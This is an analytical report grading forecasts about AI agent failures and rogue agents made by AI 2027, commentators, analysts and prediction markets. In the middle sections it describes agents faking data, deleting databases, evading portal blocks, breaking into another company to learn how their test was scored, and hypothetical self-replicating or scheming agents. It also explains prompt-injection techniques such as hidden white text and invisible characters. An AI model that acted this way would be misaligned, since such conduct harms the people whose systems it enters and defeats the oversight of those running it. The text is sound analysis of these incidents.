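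These passages are mainly about how often agents fail. Their funny stories of bungled tasks imply that the typical failure is mild, but they don't rule out a serious one. So the deletion of a live database by Replit's agent in July 2025 did not prove the "stumbling agents" chapter wrong.

In AI 2027's chapters on 2026, OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research and China pools its computing power. By the end of the year, AI has taken some jobs and 10,000 people protest in Washington. No agent does serious damage, and the main security worry is that Chinese spies will steal OpenBrain's model.

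In AI 2027, the first agent that might be dangerous by itself appears in January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The team does not know whether it would try to.

### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

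The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. AI 2027 forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, with Claude Opus 4.1. At the end of the year the best score was still only 81%. Respondents to a survey of predictions for 2025 were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by then.

The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Giving each of the 15 individual predictions equal weight would raise it to 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and Kokotajlo and Lifland did not want one subject to count for so much. Some predictions were close. For example, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

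The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that the 65% average hides the most important miss. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI's boost to research at AI companies was only 17% of what they had predicted. The newsletter argues that the average mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world.

Neither percentage measures how reliable agents were, which Kokotajlo and Lifland assess in words. They call the passage about unreliable agents and bungled tasks "broadly accurate" and add that coding agents were possibly a little more reliable than they had expected. They were assessing their own forecast, but the benchmark results from 2025 support their assessment.

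*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's forum post from autumn 2025, gives a more generous assessment, concluding that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. That conclusion is wrong if it includes the SWE-bench score, which was still below the mid-year prediction in December.

### Slower progress, earlier trouble

Later gradings cover part of 2026. *AI 2027 tracker*, which its author posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, follows 53 predictions. The author works on companies' use of AI in Hamburg and has no connection with the scenario's team. The ratings were:

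| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The author's headline figure is 51%, with 27 of the 53 predictions on track or better. Excluding the predictions rated "emerging" or untestable raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. Both figures also depend on how one person divided a long story into separate predictions, so they are a rough guide at best.

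The author also noticed a more useful pattern, "risks before capabilities". Most predictions about what AI could do were running late, but several about security came true early. In the scenario, Agent-2 nearly matches the best human hackers in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

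The Hugging Face intrusion, three months after the tracker's post, fits this pattern. *AI 2027* came out 21 months before January 2027, its date for Agent-2. At 65% of the predicted pace, that progress would take about 32 months, putting a real agent with Agent-2's abilities around December 2027. OpenAI's agents did much of the hacking described for Agent-2 in July 2026, after 15 months. The match is incomplete because nobody has reported that they set up lasting copies of themselves elsewhere.

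The estimated pace has since changed too. METR estimates that Anthropic's current pace of AI progress is roughly double its past average. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

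The team's forecasts had already moved later and then earlier. According to FutureSearch, a company that helped produce the scenario's timeline, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms the best engineers at coding had slipped to late 2029 by January 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved a similar milestone up to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

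The scenario looked slow and then fast, depending on the month and the measure. METR's estimate is also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Faster research is also weak evidence about whether agents are reliable or harmless.

### The MechaHitler question

AI 2027 makes only one explicit claim about the severity of real incidents before 2027. Its late-2025 chapter says that by then AI in real use no longer produces incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Its examples of those earlier incidents are Google's Gemini telling a user to die and "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaving erratically and threatening people.

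According to a footnote that narrows the claim, these incidents were interesting because users had apparently not prompted or encouraged the models to say such things, and people were still expected to be able to coax all sorts of statements out of AI in 2025.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists the incident as a potential counterexample because it was as extreme as the earlier ones. But the incident was partly the users' doing and partly Grok's, and Kokotajlo and Lifland leave open how much it should count.

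The claim appears in the chapter for late 2025, after Grok's outburst in July, so the prediction could be correct even if the outburst counts as unprompted. But someone reading the scenario in April 2025 would probably have concluded that such incidents had already stopped, and they had not.

The wording also describes shocking behavior more than damage. The deleted home folder and Amazon's Kiro outage, both from late 2025, did more practical harm than a rude chatbot, but neither resembles the examples given. The claim holds up for late 2025 if "extreme" means disturbing, but it is doubtful if "extreme" means harmful.

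The Hugging Face intrusion is not a counterexample on either reading, because the claim is about AI in real use in late 2025 and the intrusion happened during an internal test in 2026.

AI 2027 was less accurate about lying. In the scenario, Agent-1 lies in more serious ways, such as hiding evidence that it failed at a task, only in "a few rigged demos". But Replit's agent had already faked data in a real project in July 2025.

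### Harms expected more rogue agents

Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. Harms replied to the scenario chapter by chapter within a week of its publication. The full comment on the mid-2025 chapter is "Full agreement," and the comment on the late-2026 chapter is the same.

Harms expected a less orderly world than the one in AI 2027, with worse information security, less concern for safety and "more rogue agents". Harms predicted that by August 2027, agents would have tried to escape their data centres and lied to their operators. Less capable agents would already be loose on the internet, earning money mostly by flattering people and begging.

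Events have supported Harms's general point. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Weak information security, which Harms had also expected, contributed.

But Harms did not date any of this to 2026, and he fully agreed with a chapter about late 2026 in which no agent goes rogue. The trouble came about a year earlier than the reply suggests. There is no good evidence yet of the begging agents, which were forecast for a date still months away.

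Harms also expected almost nobody except alignment researchers to care about escape attempts. That already looks wrong, because on 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", where METR's president testified (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

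Ånestrand's scenario branches off from *AI 2027* in mid-2026 and is much closer to an early-disaster forecast. It runs as follows:

1. In early 2026 a company develops the first AI that can copy itself across rented computers without human help.
2. About six months later, a developer releases a similarly capable model for anyone to download. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with instructions and some cryptocurrency to get started.
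3. The copies multiply exponentially. The public panics briefly, and governments form teams to hunt the copies down and begin to monitor computing power.
4. By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running, and by spring 2027 about a million.

Ånestrand divides the November population by purpose. About 70% earn money, legally or not, mostly for whoever launched them. Another 20% carry out cyberwarfare with government support, 7% pursue other goals, such as spreading a message, and 3%, or about 3,000 copies, try to do harm.

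The destructive copies attack power grids, water treatment plants and ports. Most attacks fail because these AIs are only about as good at hacking as human professionals. But they also pick victims that have weaker defences because human attackers usually ignore them, such as disaster relief operations. Poorer countries suffer most. The copies cannot yet crash financial markets or give terrorists useful help with weapons of mass destruction. In *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a companion post, Ånestrand calls these early AIs "too dumb" for a larger role.

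This forecast failed on its main point. In the scenario, the population alarms the public and forces governments to act, and nothing like that had happened by early December 2026. A hidden population of that size is conceivable, but it would not fit the scenario.

Some of the scenario's background conditions look closer to what happened. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models in autumn 2026, and the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure. But people were directing those attacks, so they were misuse under the definitions used here. Much of what Ånestrand calls "rogue" would also be misuse, at least when someone first launches it. Agents that keep themselves going after a criminal launches them have not appeared.

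### The claims graded

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: agents are unreliable and bungle tasks in funny ways | Mid-2025 | Agents failed most office tasks, and one ran a shop at a loss | Right |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Wrong, too fast |
| *AI 2027*: no incidents in real use as extreme as in 2023–2024 | Late 2025 | Grok's outburst came in July; later accidents were of a different kind | Probably right as written |
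| *AI 2027*: serious lying only in rigged demonstrations | Late 2025 | Replit's agent faked data in real use | Wrong, too mild |
| *AI 2027*: agents resemble a "scatterbrained employee" | Early 2026 | Agents were strong at clear coding tasks and unreliable at long ones | Right |
| *AI 2027*: an agent might be able to escape and replicate | January 2027 | Agents broke into outside servers in July 2026, with no known lasting copies | Not yet due; partly early |
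| Harms: more rogue agents than in the scenario | No date; examples in August 2027 | Agents from two companies broke into others in 2026 | Right direction, but no early date |
| Ånestrand: a first wave of self-copying AIs | Mid-2026 | No known wave | Wrong |
| Ånestrand: about 100,000 copies | November 2026 | No evidence of any such population | Wrong |
| Ånestrand: rogue AIs attack infrastructure, mostly without success | November 2026 | The FBI warned of AI-enabled targeting by people | Wrong about who would do it |

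### Whether silence counts as a forecast

No agent does serious harm in the scenario's 2026 chapters, but in July 2026 about 700 agents joined an attack on another company. This is the scenario's largest omission, and the table does not list it.

A story that always takes the most likely next step will leave out surprises, even if its writers expect some. Suppose 20 possible surprises each have an independent 10% chance of happening in a given year. Each is unlikely, so the story includes none of them, but the chance that at least one happens is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). Harms calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" for this reason, and concedes that adding a few strange events would not fix it, because those particular events would probably not happen.

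Even so, the omission is some evidence that the authors did not think an attack by a leading company's own agents was more likely than not by the end of 2026. They were aiming for accuracy and would presumably have included such an attack if they had expected one, because it would have changed how OpenBrain and the government behaved in the rest of the story.

Kokotajlo seems to read the scenario similarly. When Second Thoughts raised the subject of AI propaganda, he replied that there could not have been less of it than in *AI 2027*, because the scenario depicted hardly any by mid-2026. By the same reasoning, agents misbehaved more seriously in 2026 than the scenario depicted.

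That puts the implied probability below 50%, which is too vague for a Brier score. A forecast of 40% would score 0.36 on the July intrusion, an ordinary miss, while a forecast of 5% would score 0.90, a bad one. The text doesn't show which number is closer to what was meant.

In the ending of AI 2027 where the race between AI companies continues, people in December 2027 look back on old warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true. The assumption that no such disaster happens by then has held up so far, and no agent accident is known to have cost even $100 million.

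The scenario's agents also misbehave differently from the real ones. Agent-4, a later OpenBrain model that secretly works against the company, does not try to leave its data centre, because quiet cooperation wins it more trust and a chance to shape its successor. OpenAI's agents broke into another company for clues about how their test was scored, and left thousands of log entries behind. Readers who used the scenario to decide what to watch for in 2026 would have looked for Chinese spies rather than this kind of attack. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) warned that companies with automated research would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the roughly one thousand involved in the attack.

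## Dated predictions by commentators and industry analysts

Commentators who expected unreliable agents have done better so far than those who expected an agent to cause a disaster, but their predictions were also easier to get right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly predicted that agents would be unreliable in 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought agents would need about a decade to work like employees. His estimate now looks slow, but the decade doesn't end until 2035. Otter predicted that an agent would ruin a listed company, and there is no known case of this. The advisory firm Forrester predicted a breach followed by dismissals. The breach has arguably happened, but the dismissals have not.

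### Marcus on reliability

In January 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the end of that year, sorted by how confident he was. He predicted with high confidence that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. He gave no separate argument for agents, but just before this prediction he wrote that generative AI would continue to be unreliable, make things up and reason badly. An agent built on such a model would have the same faults.

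The prediction was right. Agents still failed most simulated office tasks in 2025 and did not match people on short computer tasks until December.

Programming is the hardest case for Marcus's forecast, because agents were already popular with programmers and programming is hardly a "very narrow" use. By October, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had accepted that 2025 was the year of agents. But an agent can be useful without being reliable if a programmer checks its work. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy later judged that coding agents "basically didn't work before December".

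The prediction has no Brier score because it was stated with "high confidence" rather than a numerical probability. It also expired at the end of 2025, so it isn't evidence about agents in 2026.

In the same list, Marcus predicted with low confidence that "we may well see" a large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI played an important causal role. The espionage campaign Anthropic discovered that September fits fairly well, if an attack on about 30 organisations counts as large-scale. But the prediction had little risk of being wrong, because it said only that such an attack "may well" happen.

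### The security nightmare

Marcus belongs to both camps. Responding to the British government's plan to "mainline" AI into the economy, Marcus, in *LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones*, warned that easily manipulated agents "are going to cause massive harm". He developed the argument in August 2025 with Nathan Hamiel, a researcher at the company Kudelski Security. Marcus and Hamiel (2025), in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, reason as follows:

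1. A language model does not fully understand the text it reads, so an attacker can slip instructions into that text and the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection.
2. Coding agents read a lot of text by strangers, including public code and its documentation.
3. Developers let these agents run commands and change files, sometimes without asking for confirmation.
4. An attacker who plants the right text can therefore take over a developer's computer.

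Their examples come from the Black Hat security conference. Researchers from the chipmaker Nvidia hid instructions in white text on a white background and in characters that a model can read but a screen does not display. They put some of these invisible characters in a shared settings file that appeared to contain only a request to write secure code.

Hamiel and a colleague also got CodeRabbit, a popular code review tool, to run their own program. They could then have read and changed more than a million code repositories. They reported the flaw, and CodeRabbit fixed it. They had exploited ordinary software that CodeRabbit used rather than tricking a model, so this example is better evidence about excessive permissions than about unreliable AI.

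The essay shows how one fault, misreading instructions, can lead to both clumsiness and disaster. A model with this fault will botch some jobs on its own, and an attacker can deliberately cause the same mistake. Marcus and Hamiel expected developers to make this worse by giving agents far too much access for convenience.

Later evidence supports what they said about the weakness. Fortune (2025) reported in December that researchers had found critical flaws of this kind throughout the year in coding tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, described a test of 8,265 files that websites publish to guide AI models. Researchers found that 120 of them referred to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and uploaded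 harmless software that would contact their server if anyone ran it, which first happened within an hour.

There is much less evidence of great damage. For comparison, the essay mentions WannaCry, a 2017 computer attack that cost an estimated $4 billion. No published case of a hijacked coding agent has caused losses near that size. The essay was right about the weakness, but its warning of a disaster cannot be graded because it gave no deadline or loss threshold.

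### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran Tesla's computer-vision work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that agents "just don't work" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He added, "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues."

Karpathy's ten-year estimate was for an agent that a company could treat like an employee or intern, which, as Willison noticed, is a stricter definition than the usual one. Karpathy called the early agents "extremely impressive" and used them every day, so the estimate should not be read as a claim that useful agents were ten years away. Coacci (2025) presented the remark as news for employees who feared losing their jobs to agents, and the stricter definition is the relevant one for that concern.

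Patel asked why it would take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy answered that the problems were solvable but difficult, and that after about 15 years in the field "it just feels like a decade to me". His estimate was a guess based on experience, not a calculation. That experience included an early OpenAI project to build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, which he now thinks came far too early.

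Andrej Karpathy changed his view of coding agents within about three months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that in February he described an agent building a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job he thought would have taken a weekend three months earlier. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises a later interview in which he again named December 2025 as the turning point.

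Karpathy's new statements were about programming, and none of them gave a new date to replace his estimate of a decade, so The Decoder goes too far in calling this a complete reversal. He still told programmers to watch agents "like a hawk" because they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking.

The obstacles he listed in October have fared differently:

- **Computer use.** Agents matched people on OSWorld's short tasks two months after the interview.
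- **Learning on the job.** This still seems to be missing. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from an annual review of the field, lists as an open forecast that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without a new model.
- **Doing an employee's work.** None of the models that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met its standard for staff.

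Karpathy was too pessimistic about programming and computer use, but his full forecast is still open because only about 14 months of the decade have passed. His forecast doesn't cover how much harm agents would do, so it supports only the part of the clumsy-agent forecast about frequent failure.

### Otter's ruined company

Otter expected an agent to "bring a significant listed company to its knees" within about 18 months. He presented the prediction at the annual meeting of the venture-capital firm Acadian Ventures and posted it the following week. A reader's comment places the post in 2025 but doesn't give the month, so the deadline falls between mid-2026 and mid-2027.

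Otter bases his argument on companies' experience with business-management software in the late 1990s. Besides FoxMeyer's bankruptcy, he recalls that the chocolate maker Hershey missed Halloween deliveries and that Nike's share price fell by 20%. Most companies installed the software without a disaster, but he expects agents to cause some equally serious failures if they are even partly as powerful as their supporters believe. He considers serious damage "pretty much inevitable", with or without human supervision.

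This is a better argument that some company will eventually fail than that one will fail within 18 months. Suppose 5,000 listed companies trust agents with work they cannot survive without, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of ruin. The chance that at least one is ruined within 18 months is then about 53%. If only 500 companies do so, the chance falls to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the forecast depends heavily on how quickly companies hand over vital work.

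The comparison with the 1990s is also imperfect. Many victims of agent accidents could recover their data because someone else held a copy, while a company that moved its orders and stock to new software in the 1990s could not easily go back.

No known event fits the prediction. Amazon is a significant listed company, but the Kiro outage was far too small. Binance lost much more, but it is not listed, and thieves caused the loss. Binance also survived, and its co-chief executive, still in office, announced that it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026).

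We therefore provisionally grade the prediction as wrong, though its deadline may not have passed. A company might blame bad results on something other than its agent, but it would struggle to hide a bankruptcy.

### Forrester's breach and dismissals

Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that an "agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals" by the end of 2026. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2025) reported this on 2 October 2025 as a forecast of the "first" such breach. Forrester's own summary does not include that word, so an earlier breach would not make the forecast wrong.

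Forrester reasoned that generative AI had already caused several data breaches and that companies were starting to build agents into their operations. It said that without suitable limits, agents might sacrifice accuracy for speed, especially when dealing directly with customers. Paddy Harrington, the analyst named in Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* report, thought dismissals would be unfair because such breaches result from a series of failures, not one person's mistake.

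The best candidate for the predicted breach is an incident in Australia on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent looking up public medical spending got around the blocks on a government portal for Medicare statistics. Human Resources Director's *AI data breach exposes gaps in Australia's government cyber defences* (2026) reports that the agent accessed unpublished health statistics and internal file names, but apparently no individual patient's details. On 10 September OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal by emailing its public inbox, and the prime minister confirmed the breach later that month.

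This was a public breach caused by an agent, but the agent was working on an internal OpenAI evaluation, whereas Forrester was writing about companies that deploy agents. The PocketOS accident involved an agent in ordinary use, but it destroyed data rather than exposing it. Binance's AI tool was also in ordinary use, but it may not have been an agent. The breach half of the prediction is right if an internal evaluation counts as a deployment, and otherwise unproven.

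There is no known case of the other half of the prediction, that employees would be dismissed over a breach caused by an agent. The nearest dismissals were at OpenAI, which fired three employees in October 2026 and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, The Straits Times, 2026). *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly shared details with an outside AI testing group. The three dispute OpenAI's account (Associated Press, October 2026). OpenAI did not accuse them of deploying an agent that caused a breach.

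Dismissals are easier to miss than breaches because companies rarely announce why they fired an engineer. Even so, Forrester predicted both a breach and dismissals, so the whole forecast provisionally counts as wrong.

Like Marcus, Forrester made predictions on both sides. For 2025 it forecast that three out of four companies trying to build ambitious agent systems on their own would fail. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* counts this as correct, citing an MIT report that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI and estimating that agents were "in the same ballpark". The prediction may have been right, but this is weak support for it, because the MIT figure does not measure how many companies tried to build their own agents or how many of them failed.

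Gartner, another advisory firm, predicted in March 2025 that within two years agents would halve the time attackers need to take over exposed accounts, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. The forecast is about misuse and isn't due until March 2027.

### An emergency debate that did not happen

The State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. One prediction on its 2025 list was that a cyberattack driven by deepfakes or agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations.

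The State of AI Report grades this prediction "partial" because AI risks reached the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, but it acknowledges that it could not establish that an attack had triggered an emergency debate. "Partial" is generous, and a stricter grader would call the prediction a miss. The attack and the emergency made the prediction specific, and the Security Council had already debated AI in 2023, so another discussion was not surprising.

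The State of AI Report (2026) graded its 2025 list of predictions as two hits, five partials and three misses. It defines a partial as a prediction that had the right direction but failed a specific condition, and says readers should treat such grades "with appropriate suspicion". The success rate is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partials get half credit.

### Amodei's date for dangerous autonomy

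Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the best-known early dates for dangerous autonomy in an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times. He thought models could reach level 4 on Anthropic's danger scale between 2025 and 2028, as This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able* reports. A level 4 model might greatly strengthen a hostile state's military or come close to being able to "replicate and survive in the wild". Amodei placed the models of the time at level 2 on the scale, which Anthropic based on virology laboratory safety levels.

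This forecast was about ability, not damage. It also gave a range of dates for something that "could" happen, so the absence of self-copying agents in 2025 did not prove it wrong. OpenAI's agents came closer in July 2026, but they left no known lasting copies. The State of AI Report still treats a deployed agent that survives outside its environment as a prediction for 2027.

The military part of the forecast is harder to judge. The 2025 espionage campaign showed that a state-linked group could delegate most of the hands-on work to an agent, but it did not establish that this gave the state a large advantage. The forecast remains open until the end of 2028.

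### Which predictions people remember

Most of these forecasters had something to gain from attention, though that doesn't make them wrong.

| Forecaster and claim | Deadline | Grade in early December 2026 | What the forecaster had to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: agents far from reliable | End of 2025 | Right | A newsletter that depends on its readers' support |
| Marcus and Hamiel: coding agents a security nightmare | None | Right about the weakness; no grade for the harm | The newsletter; Hamiel works for a security company |
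| Karpathy: about a decade to agents like employees | About 2035 | Open; too slow on coding and computer use | No obvious product tied to the claim |
| Otter: a listed company brought to its knees | Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | Provisionally wrong | An investment thesis, presented at a venture firm's meeting |
| Forrester: a breach and dismissals | End of 2026 | Breach arguable, dismissals unknown; provisionally wrong as a whole | Advice on preventing such breaches |
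| State of AI Report: an attack triggers an emergency debate | Autumn 2026 | "Partial" by its own grading; a miss on a strict reading | The reputation of the investor who publishes it |
| Amodei: dangerous autonomy possible | 2025–2028 | Open | Anthropic's AI models |

Forrester has the most direct interest, since after its warning it recommends its own security framework and invites readers to book a session with its analysts. Amodei's interest is less clear. Warning that models will soon be dangerous also advertises how capable they are, but it could lead to rules that restrict his company.

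These seven predictions are not a random sample. Dramatic forecasts get headlines when they are made and again if they come true, while forecasts of moderate problems get little attention. The pool of predictions is also very large. GovTech's yearly round-up of security predictions from companies, media and other commentators put agents at the top of its list of trends for 2025. If 200 bold predictions each have a 5% chance of coming true, about ten will do so even if the forecasters have no special insight, and quoting only those ten would make their forecasters look prophetic.

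People also repeat spectacular misses, so selection can make forecasters look foolish. Karpathy's remark that agents "just don't work" became more famous because he changed his mind so soon after making it.

Complete lists of graded predictions are better evidence of skill than memorable quotations. The State of AI Report publishes every grade since 2018, and 33 of its 69 graded predictions were fully correct. Forrester reviewed only some of its predictions for 2025, so its four hits and two misses are little evidence of how the rest turned out.

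A fair comparison of the two camps requires probabilities, even with a complete list of their predictions. Marcus predicted that a known weakness would last another year, which was likely from the start. Otter predicted that a rare event would happen within a short period, but gave no probability.

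## Prediction markets on large losses caused by AI

In late October 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 25% chance that a single AI-caused incident would kill at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion by the end of 2026. No incident in the record clearly qualifies, so the provisional outcome is no. The Binance theft was large enough, but people planned it and could probably have done it without AI. Agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion by themselves, but there is no evidence that it cost close to $1 billion. A 25% forecast scores well if the answer stays no, but so does any low forecast, and only 71 people had traded on the question.

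### How play money yields a probability

Manifold users bet with mana, a play currency they can't cash out. A "yes" share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" share does the reverse. Someone who thinks an event has a 40% chance should pay up to 0.40 mana for a "yes" share. If the price is 0.25, that person buys and the price rises. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% buys "no" shares instead, which pushes the "yes" price down. People therefore read the "yes" price as the traders' combined estimate of the probability.

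A program called an automated market maker sells the shares. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, give the rule it follows. If the program holds *y* yes shares and *n* no shares, then

price of a yes share = *n* / (*n* + *y*),

and each trade must leave the product *y* × *n* unchanged. An invented example shows how this works:

1. The program holds 300 yes shares and 100 no shares, so the price is 100/400, or 25%. The product is 30,000.
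2. A trader pays 20 mana for yes shares. The program turns the payment into 20 new shares of each kind and now holds 320 yes and 120 no.
3. It gives the trader yes shares until the product is back to 30,000. That leaves it with 250 yes shares, so the trader gets 70.
4. The new price is 120/370, or about 32%.

One bet of 20 mana moved the probability by seven points. The same bet would barely move a market whose program held thousands of shares.

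How a market's price relates to its traders' beliefs depends on the assumptions used. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes a proof by the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz that, under one common assumption about how traders treat risk, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much each can bet. A trader with 1,000 mana who believes 10% and another with 200 mana who believes 70% would produce a price of 20%, although the plain average of their beliefs is 40%. The economist Charles Manski showed that under other assumptions, the price only gives a range that contains the average belief.

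### Why a few dozen traders are a weak signal

In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied thousands of Manifold markets and found that events outside the question-writer's own life happened about as often as the final prices implied, with a gap of 0.9 percentage points. The typical market of this kind had only 12 traders besides its creator, so 71 traders is a lot for Manifold.

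But an average over thousands of questions can hide large errors in a few of them. Most of those questions were about subjects such as elections, sports and product launches, where traders have plenty of past results to learn from, but there is no such record for billion-dollar AI disasters. Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that bettors tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes, especially when the deadline is far away. If that applies here, 25% was probably too high from the start.

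Errors in market prices can also last. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly moved the prices of 817 Manifold markets up five points, down five points or not at all. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices were easier to move in markets with fewer traders. A market on an AI disaster could therefore be at 25% instead of 20% because of one careless bet months earlier.

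*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that even on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money, prices on political questions were often too close to 50%. It concludes that nobody should treat raw prices as "context-free probabilities".

### The billion-dollar question

The software developer or hobbyist who creates a Manifold question writes its rules and decides its outcome. Oleg Eterevsky created the main one and promised not to bet on it. Its traders give a separate probability for each deadline, from "2025 or earlier" to "2030 or earlier".

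In July 2025, Manifold showed 34% for "2026 or earlier" and 15% for "2025 or earlier". By late October, Manifold showed 25% and 8%. Those prices include the chance of a disaster in 2025, so the chance for 2026 alone, if 2025 passed without one, has to be worked out:

chance for 2026 = (0.25 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 18.5%.

The same calculation with the July prices gives about 22%. So traders had become only slightly less worried about 2026, and much of the drop from 34% to 25% happened because less of 2025 remained.

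There was little trading behind these prices. In July, all six prices and the number of traders (70) were the same as Manifold had shown in April, and only one new trader joined between July and October. The July prices also implied that, if no disaster had happened earlier, the chance of one was about 4% in 2029 and about 36% in 2030. It is hard to think of a reason for that jump, which had mostly disappeared by October, so probably nobody had bothered to correct the prices.

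The question also covers far more than agents. Eterevsky's examples of qualifying events include an aircraft flown by an AI crashing and a chatbot convincing 100 people to kill themselves. So the 25% is an upper limit on the chance these traders gave to a disaster caused by an agent.

### Other forecasts of large losses

The question about deaths or losses within three days is part of a longer questionnaire by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that people make confident but vague claims about AI and then forget them. His questionnaire has about 30 precise questions, and he offered to email participants their old answers once a year. Half the questions ask for the probability of an event, and the others ask for a range that the participant is 90% sure will contain the answer. Someone whose range for the worst loss ended at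 $500 million would be giving at most a 10% chance to a loss of $1 billion.

A Manifold user turned the question into a market on the worst loss by 2027. In December 2025, Manifold showed these prices:

| Worst loss within three days | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under $100 million or 100 deaths | 64% |
| $100–500 million or 100–500 deaths | 14% |
| $500 million–$1 billion or 500–1,000 deaths | 6% |
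| $1–10 billion or 1,000–10,000 deaths | 5% |
| $10–100 billion or 10,000–100,000 deaths | 5% |
| More than $100 billion or 100,000 deaths | 5% |

The probabilities for disasters causing at least $1 billion in losses or 1,000 deaths add up to 15%. But only three people had traded, and the last three rows suggest they had not thought hard about the largest disasters, since a loss of more than $100 billion should be much less likely than one of a few billion.

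Two later Manifold markets cover only 2026. The question about a major company damaged by its own agent stood at 21% in April 2026, with seven traders. The question about a loss of control costing more than $100 million rose from 22% on 19 April, with 23 traders, to 25% on 9 May, with 26. These forecasts predate the Hugging Face intrusion and the Binance theft, so hindsight about those events did not affect them.

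The two prices are only four points apart, which looks more like the result of thin trading than of considered judgment. A $1 billion loss to a large company from its own agent is a much narrower event than a $100 million loss of control anywhere, although the company question also counts a bankruptcy or a halving of the company's market value. About nine in ten of the comparable markets that Chen and colleagues sampled opened at 50%, so a price of 21% may partly reflect how far seven people had chosen to push it down.

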